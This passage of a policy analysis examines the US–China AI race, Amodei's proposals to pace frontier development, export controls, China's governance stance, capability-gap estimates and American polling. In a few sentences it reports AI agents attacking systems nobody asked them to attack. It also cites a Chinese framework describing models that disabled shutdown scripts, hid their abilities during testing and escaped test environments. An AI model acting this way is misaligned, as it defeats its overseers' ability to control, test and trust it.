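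After that the industry became cautious. By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general election races, according to Sledge. The biggest exception was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

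These results suggest that the industry cannot buy public support for rapid AI development. The money may still influence politicians, since any state legislator considering a safety law has now seen how much the industry will spend in opposition. Spending by Anthropic, which has cited China for years but has also paid for a campaign for more rules, complicates the claim that AI companies simply pay for deregulation.

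### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues present the "missile gap" as a case of rivals who could not see each other's strength, but people at home also profited from the threat.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. A panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower warned in November that Soviet missiles could threaten America's bombers by 1959. Intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, spoke of 3,000. Symington got some of his information from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become a vice-president of Convair, which built America's Atlas missile.

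American U-2 spy planes found little sign of such a force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and Eisenhower would not reveal the flights to answer his critics. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign and won. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence still believed the Soviets had about 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought there were only a few. In September, after studying satellite photographs, analysts cut the official estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Soviets actually had 4.

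After the correction, the Kennedy administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, built by Boeing. The Air Force had wanted far more, and by several accounts Defense Secretary Robert McNamara considered 1,000 the fewest that Congress would accept. Kennedy had gained an election issue, the Air Force a much larger missile force, and the contractors years of work.

But the fear of a missile gap was partly sincere. The Central Intelligence Agency, which had no financial stake in missiles, also overestimated the Soviet force, and Moscow's boasts encouraged the mistake. The clearest signs of self-interest are that each service's estimates suited its budget and that the programme shrank little once the gap had vanished.

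The comparison with AI is limited because most of the Soviet missiles did not exist, whereas anyone can download and test strong Chinese models. The Wire China disputes that China is racing to AGI but says that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have set the world standard for open-source performance.

### Sincere fear and convenient fear

An argument can serve the person making it and still be true. The threat from China could be large even if every AI executive exaggerated it. China could also gain from better military AI or cyberattacks without pursuing superintelligence, so much of the worry would remain even if there were no race to AGI.

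Many people who fear China also have no commercial interest in a race. The historian Niall Ferguson treats the contest between the superpowers as real and, like the one between companies, barely controlled (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling certain chips to China, some of the angriest objections came from national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Their fear of China led them to oppose the interests of America's most valuable chip company. Transformer reports that Biden's senior officials brought up China in every background conversation with reporters, which suggests that it was more than a public slogan to them.

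Whether speakers accept what their fear of China implies, even when it goes against their interests, is a better guide to their sincerity than their income. Nvidia fails this test because it invokes the contest with China while asking to sell China chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge. Soon after publishing his warning, he started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. A sincere believer might well invest that way, but these investments pay off if Americans build quickly, whether or not China is racing. But he also wanted the government to take over the leading laboratories, which few of their investors would welcome.

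Anthropic's record offers evidence both for and against this view. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, but in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. A company that asks for rules that would bind it takes on a burden, although a large company can bear such rules more easily than a small one.

It also matters whether a demand changes when the facts or beliefs behind it change. Several Trump officials dismissed the idea that AGI was near, which had justified Biden's chip controls. They still spoke of a race, but now it was a race for market share. This could be an honest change of strategy, but it shows how easily officials can keep talking about a race after dropping the original reason for it.

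The most useful evidence would be internal company emails and forecasts, which would show whether executives plan for the Chinese threat they describe in public, for instance by spending heavily to stop Chinese spies from stealing their models. Negotiations could also provide evidence, because people who sincerely fear China should want an agreement that reliably held it back, even if it also slowed American companies. Some would refuse because they doubted that Beijing would comply, but they should be able to say what inspections would change their minds.

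## The view that the leader can slow down and stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a large lead first and slow down later. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies proposed slowing down with the lead the country already had. Like the US government, they fear a Chinese victory, but they think the leading country can be somewhat cautious without losing its lead.

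### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training or technical progress. His first reason was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

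The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside testers the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support, because they raise legal problems.
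3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei expected coordinated pacing to preserve both the companies' commercial positions and the American lead. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Amodei also wanted stronger chip export controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that distil American models, to protect that lead.

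Amodei had changed his mind. In January 2026 he thought a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on without the democracies, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger.

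Others in the industry had been moving toward a similar view. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

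*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. The head of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had disagreed two days earlier.

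### What the companies have done since

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident forced the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

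Amodei announced both steps on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a federal law with a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The law would let the government block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay hours later. They want shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that they name no one to enforce those limits.

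In September Amodei suggested two forms for such a limit, a cap on the computing power used for research or thresholds for what a model can do. By November he preferred the thresholds. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on 4 December, gives a reason to prefer them. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 order required reports only on models above that figure, so it would not have covered these. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. This complicates a plan to stay ahead of China, because ideas cross borders more easily than chips do.

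The voluntary measures are small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The table gives his median estimate of the delay from each, assuming developers apply the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
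|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has promised | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay has even less effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

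### How long a lead would last

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. This is fairly generous, since Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose too that Washington wants to keep three months of that lead, and that American developers slow to half their normal pace. The time they gain then depends on how fast China moves.

| China's pace, compared with the normal American pace | Months until the lead falls to three | Extra time gained for safety |
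|---|---|---|
| 80%, because export controls hold it back | 20 | 10 months |
| 100% | 12 | 6 months |
| 120%, because of theft and copying | About 9 | About 4 months |

In the middle row, the United States makes six months' worth of progress in a year while China makes twelve, so the American lead shrinks from nine months to three. American researchers get a year to prepare for models that would otherwise have arrived in six months. If both countries normally progress at the same pace, the lead shrinks by one month for each month gained for safety.

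No row in the table reaches the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If export controls held China to 80% of its normal pace, a gentler slowdown would gain more time than a complete stop. A complete stop would use up the spare six months of lead in seven and a half months, gaining the same amount of time. At 60% of its normal pace, the United States could continue for 30 months before using up the spare lead, and would gain 12 months. At 80%, it could continue indefinitely with its lead intact, gaining about 2.4 months a year.

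This favours pacing over pausing only if the danger is some way off. If a dangerous ability is six months of normal progress away, moving at 60% of normal speed delays it by four months, while a complete stop delays it by seven and a half months. Amodei's own warning about the internet suggests that some dangers are close.

Copying shortens a lead, but it may also mean the leader loses less of it by slowing down, because a company that learns from American models has less to learn when they improve slowly. If half of China's progress came from copying, halving the American pace would cut the Chinese pace to 75% of its earlier level, and the lead in the middle row would last 24 months instead of 12. The Chinese pace would fall only after developers there had learned what they could from existing models. Theft of the best American model would remove most of the lead at once, so this plan depends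 heavily on the security work behind Anthropic's delay.

A single model release can also shrink the lead suddenly. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. A government that had planned to use a year of that lead to slow down would have had to change its plan immediately.

### The tool the plan depends on

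Export controls are the main way to keep China in the top row of the table. They cover chips, chip-making machines and now some remote access to American AI technology. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Tarun Chhabra, who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

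The controls seem to have had an effect. In Senate testimony in June, Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. But China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and a fivefold advantage in chips does not make AI research five times faster. So we can't tell from these figures which row of the table is right.

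Policy has changed direction several times:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | It extends the limits to the H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first rules | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration restricts the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
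| Summer 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department adds its rule on remote access | Tighter |

Changes like these make the controls less effective, because Chinese buyers can stock up whenever the rules allow. DeepSeek reported using H800s to train the model underlying R1, and Anthropic thinks the company probably obtained them before the October 2023 rules took effect.

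Smuggling weakens the controls further, though nobody knows by how much. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and its middle estimate was 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network trading in at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. A year later Huang told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

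Congress is considering three bills that Amodei supports. One would restrict sales of advanced chips to rivals, another would require security mechanisms to detect smuggling, and the third would stop China from buying chip-making equipment through foreign suppliers. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill was to include all three, according to *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, which Rocco wrote for an advocacy group that welcomes the bills.

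### Whether any slowdown gives ground to China

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the September essay by stressing the need to stay ahead of China. Qi recounts that Johnson later ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei also opposes pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

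Johnson's worry still applies to a milder slowdown, because the United States would lose some of its lead unless something held China back. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The administration has allowed H200 sales and could win back some time by reversing that decision, which supports part of Amodei's reply.

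The value of a few months' lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why analysts who focus on models pay so little attention to factories, energy and alliances. If those matter more than a small lead in models, the United States can give up some of its lead to work on safety without losing much.

### Containment under another name

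Chinese commentators see little difference between Americans who want to slow down AI and those who don't. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Qi's article for the state newspaper Global Times, thinks American companies called for a slowdown because Chinese models were improving fast. "No company will actually slow down," Ma predicted. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

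Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample to Ma's prediction. The charge of containment is harder to answer, because Amodei openly wants to keep China behind. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was urging Washington to tighten export controls because Chinese rivals were catching up through distillation. So Beijing has no reason to see the plan as a concession.

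Tighter controls make it safer for America to slow down alone, but they also make China less willing to join in, which the plan's third step requires. Amodei wants both the controls and cooperation with China, and has praised the White House for agreeing with Beijing on a hotline for reporting incidents. America could offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, but Amodei supports "holding the line" on them.

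### Whether the leader would ever stop

Some people who want AI to slow down doubt that a company in front will give up much of its lead. Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards good safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence makes others race too, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

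Anthropic has a strong commercial incentive not to slow down. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei wrote his first essay, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that competition for money and customers is dangerous, but does not think the company winning that competition should set the pace. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse". The companies would not need to agree among themselves if the government set the limits, and Amodei's proposed law would let the government stop a training run. Until such a law passes, Anthropic mostly decides for itself how long to wait.

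Lifland's objection would remain even if every company kept its word. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

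Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. A nine-month lead with effective export controls might almost cover a year of work. If the work takes five years, the lead runs out long before then, and the United States needs China's agreement however effective the controls are.

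## The Chinese government's position, and whether China is racing

If making AI safe takes longer than any American lead can last, the outcome depends on what the Chinese government does. Supporters of racing say China will not stop. This can mean either that China will keep improving its AI or that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

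### What Beijing says it wants

President Xi Jinping set out the official position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi called AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". He said it should remain a trusted tool, always under human control, and that the United Nations should play an important part in setting the rules. He also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use about American export controls.

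Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries and welcomed the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. In November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that regional cooperation should be "open and integrated, rather than exclusive or fragmented" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

These principles serve China's interests. As the country that is behind, it gains most from sharing, and it has good relations with many of the developing countries that make up most of the UN. Beijing may also sincerely believe in the principles.

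When American executives called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on two consecutive days. On the first, he complained about "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). His second response was milder. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and that rapid progress made it more important to keep AI from getting out of control. Guo did not offer to slow down in either report.

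Chinese scholars are blunter about Washington. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that American AI policy is increasingly focused on containing China, which may push safety aside. Abiri makes a similar criticism within the American debate. Xin also warned against using AI governance to lock in some countries' existing lead, as Amodei's plan would.

### A safety document that puts innovation first

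Two days after Amodei's September essay, TC260, a national standards committee under China's internet regulator, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities after noticing they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real systems.

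Amodei had pointed to similar dangers and concluded that companies should slow down. The Chinese committee calls innovation and development the "first priority" of AI safety governance. It recommends monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with "sandboxes" where companies can test new products under supervision. It also wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. So Chinese officials know about the danger of losing control but think they can manage it while AI keeps advancing. Xi expressed the same hope in July, comparing AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability".

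The framework is guidance rather than law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a television discussion, the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That gives it more force than a voluntary pledge but less than a licence requirement.

### What the state pays for and what it regulates

China's main AI programme, AI Plus, focuses on getting AI widely used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme also supports research on better models, but China could meet these headline targets without having the best ones.

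The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the programme. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), delivered in November, presents China as a huge testing ground where companies try out farm robots, self-driving cars and delivery drones in real conditions and turn them into sources of growth.

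State funding also suggests that Beijing worries more about chips than about AI models. The national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024, while a national fund for AI companies, set up in January 2025, had 60 billion. These figures are only part of the total, because local governments and state banks spend much more.

Electricity is China's strongest input to AI. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States, and since 2022 the government has steered new data centres towards western provinces where power is cheap. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting power bills for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity for the same work, and cheap power partly makes up for this.

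China's armed forces want AI too. "Intelligentised" warfare has been part of Chinese military doctrine for years, and researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate predates ChatGPT and is probably far too low now. Military AI is a good reason for Washington to worry about China, but a country can buy drones and software for analysing intelligence without trying to build superintelligence.

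China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does. Its 2023 rules impose security assessments and content controls, and since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. They restrict what a chatbot may tell users much more than they restrict how powerful a model a company may train.

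### What the companies say they want

Some Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that his company's goal is AGI.

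These statements count against the claim that only Americans talk about such a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, yet they cite an NBC News report on the change in Chinese rhetoric. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, and customers who expect superintelligence will want a lot of it. Anyone who distrusts Sam Altman's warnings about China because of his commercial motive has the same reason to distrust Wu's promises.

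### Two readings of the same conduct

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project in 2024 both wanted the United States to plan for a serious Chinese bid for AGI. Besides the companies' aims, people who share this view can cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the Politburo's instruction to officials in April 2023 to take AGI seriously. The instruction is weaker evidence than its English translation suggests, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot.

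Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined Chinese statements and spending and found no such race. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development shows neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), Rapley argues that the United States is running sprints while China runs a marathon. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* also starts from the two countries' different strategies. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi, the United States still leads in capability while China competes "on cost, openness and distribution".

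Moonshot and other leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Americans can download and study them. This is good evidence that the Chinese government doesn't expect a few months' lead to decide the fate of the world, because a government that did would probably not allow it. But a company that is behind loses little by publishing its weights, and it gains users. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese companies kept publishing their best models after taking the lead.

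Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is also hard to reconcile with racing to build superintelligence. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. A government in a hurry would have encouraged them to buy as many as they could. Beijing seemed willing to accept slower AI progress for a while to depend less on American suppliers.

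Neither piece of evidence rules out a secret project, but a large one would need so many chips and so much power that foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument about an American project. Signs of a change would include an end to open releases by the best Chinese laboratories, restrictions on what their researchers publish, or an order to pool scarce chips in one place.

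For now, the public evidence supports the second reading of the government's aims. A few Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, and the state helps them, but the state puts most of its visible effort into spreading useful AI and making its own chips. China is still racing in a weaker sense, because it refuses to slow down while a rival is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing to superintelligence if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so.

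### How far behind China is

Most measurements of the capability gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the owner's service. This comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

The AI researcher Raschka (2026) gives one estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Another comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests into one score. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. The Stanford AI Index, as quoted by Qi, compares the United States and China directly.

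| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average lag of the best open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Lag on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Lag on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Stanford AI Index 2026 | Difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |

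The size of the gap depends a good deal on which date is used. Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. Kimi scored 337 when the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. But people could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that day the gap was only 52 days.

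A gap measured on a single day therefore depends heavily on how recently a Chinese company released a major model. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". For about two months afterwards, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models, according to the commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026), and people in China began to wonder whether the country's models were finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the open models' deficit on one widely used index from 12 points to 3.

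Epoch AI's average lag, which smooths out these swings, has risen from three months to four. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests make the trailing developers' models look better than they are. A developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions that are already on the internet. Tests also become less useful over time, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares each generation of models on the tests of its own time. By that measure, DeepSeek's V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5. But by then OpenAI had moved on to models that reason at length before answering, which did much better on harder problems.

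All these figures describe models the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and American laboratories now use such models to speed up their own research. Rapley thinks self-improving AI does not yet look imminent in China. If that is right, the research gap could widen while the product gap stays the same.

American companies say that Chinese developers keep up by distilling American models. Moonshot replies that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design. She Zongming thinks Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this claim, because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. One new version cannot settle the dispute, since it could still draw on what earlier versions had learned.

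Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability, and rejects the view that China is sure to catch up. It also predicts that closed laboratories will gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback.

The time Amodei's plan allows for safety depends on how the gap is measured. If Washington wants to keep a three-month lead, a four-month gap leaves one month for safety, while the gap of eight to ten months on the private tests leaves five to seven. These estimates are too uncertain to justify promising a long unilateral slowdown.

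### Why Beijing has reasons to continue

Beijing's fear of depending on American technology appears even in its safety documents. The committee's framework lists the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services as one of the risks of AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. So when American and Chinese officials agree to talk about AI "safety", the Americans may be thinking of AI models escaping human control while the Chinese are also thinking of access to chips.

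Economic growth is a second motive. Xi told business leaders that the economy grew by 4.6% in the first three quarters of 2026, and said innovation would drive further growth. China's working-age population is shrinking, which makes robots and automated factories more attractive. Slowing only the most advanced models would leave much of this programme unaffected, because factories rarely need the world's best model. Beijing might therefore accept limits on superintelligence much more easily than limits on AI in general.

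China has learned from export controls that Washington can use any dependence as leverage. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The reversals in American policy since then have given Chinese companies another reason to want their own suppliers, because a chip they can buy legally now may be banned next year. The result is a security dilemma, in which Washington restricts chips to protect itself and Beijing responds by building an industry that Washington cannot restrict.

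Beijing wanted independence from foreign technology before the controls, as their supporters can point out. Its industrial plan *Made in China 2025*, which set targets for replacing foreign technology, came out in 2015, seven years before the broad chip controls. Lifting the controls would not end the drive for self-reliance. But private companies would have preferred to keep buying from Nvidia, and the controls gave them a reason to join that drive.

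China is also behind, which in the model by Roussel and colleagues makes a country harder to bring into a pause. Rapley describes the Chinese attitude as telling Americans who fear their own AI to slow it down themselves. That reply leaves out the danger that an AI escaping from an American laboratory would also harm China, which the Chinese framework itself treats as serious.

### How public opinion reaches policy

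Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and no opposition party or independent union can campaign for slower AI. In surveys, Chinese people are also more positive about AI than Americans are. But the Communist Party follows public opinion closely, because widespread anger could threaten its rule. It learns about grievances through complaint hotlines, local officials, comments on draft laws and social media monitoring.

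In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 websites before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Criticism of leaders and policies often survived. The censors concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together, even when those posts supported the government.

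For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request. They replied considerably more often when the writer threatened to organise others or complain to higher officials. Local governments therefore pay more attention to people who might cause trouble, although censors work to keep such people from organising.

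Both studies predate modern AI, but the government's response to AI's effects on jobs fits the pattern. Rapley reports that the government has pressed employers to slow job losses and is increasingly worried about threats to political and social stability. A worker who has lost a job to AI can complain, and if enough others do the same, officials have a reason to act. A national movement against building superintelligence would need the kind of organisation that the state suppresses. Public opinion can therefore influence how fast companies replace workers much more easily than what Alibaba or DeepSeek tries to build.

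Discontent can also change national policy suddenly. In late 2022, protests against COVID restrictions spread to several cities, and within weeks the government abandoned most of the rules, though economic damage and the spread of the virus also pushed it to do so. A serious AI accident in China might have a similar effect. Without one, Xi could agree to limits on AI, and later abandon them, without having to answer to voters.

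## What the public wants when China is part of the question

American politicians have to answer to voters, and most voters tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson reply that slowing down could hand the lead to China. A pollster who asks only about speed doesn't make people weigh that risk, and some of the 71% in YouGov's May poll would answer differently if the question mentioned China. Most Americans want safety rules even when a pollster mentions China, but the public is divided about slowing down if it could mean falling behind.

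### The pace of AI on its own

For the May poll, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. In that poll, 71% said the pace was too fast, 27% said it was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In another YouGov (2026) poll three weeks later, 65% said too fast. Opinion had probably not softened, because the answers in the first poll add up to 100%, while those in the second leave 12% unaccounted for, presumably people who said they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% said too fast, slightly more than in the first.

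The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Fox News poll in January, 59% said too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 44%, though that was still the most common answer.

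Public concern about the pace of AI predates the security incidents of 2026. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters said they preferred slowing AI down, according to Public Citizen's digest *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Both the institute and Public Citizen campaign for regulation.

Not everyone who says AI is developing "too fast" has superintelligence in mind. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. In one poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. A pause in training the most advanced models would not stop a trucking company from buying trucks that already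 drive themselves. People can also want AI to slow down and still feel they must use it. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% said people need to keep up with it.

### How much Americans care about leading

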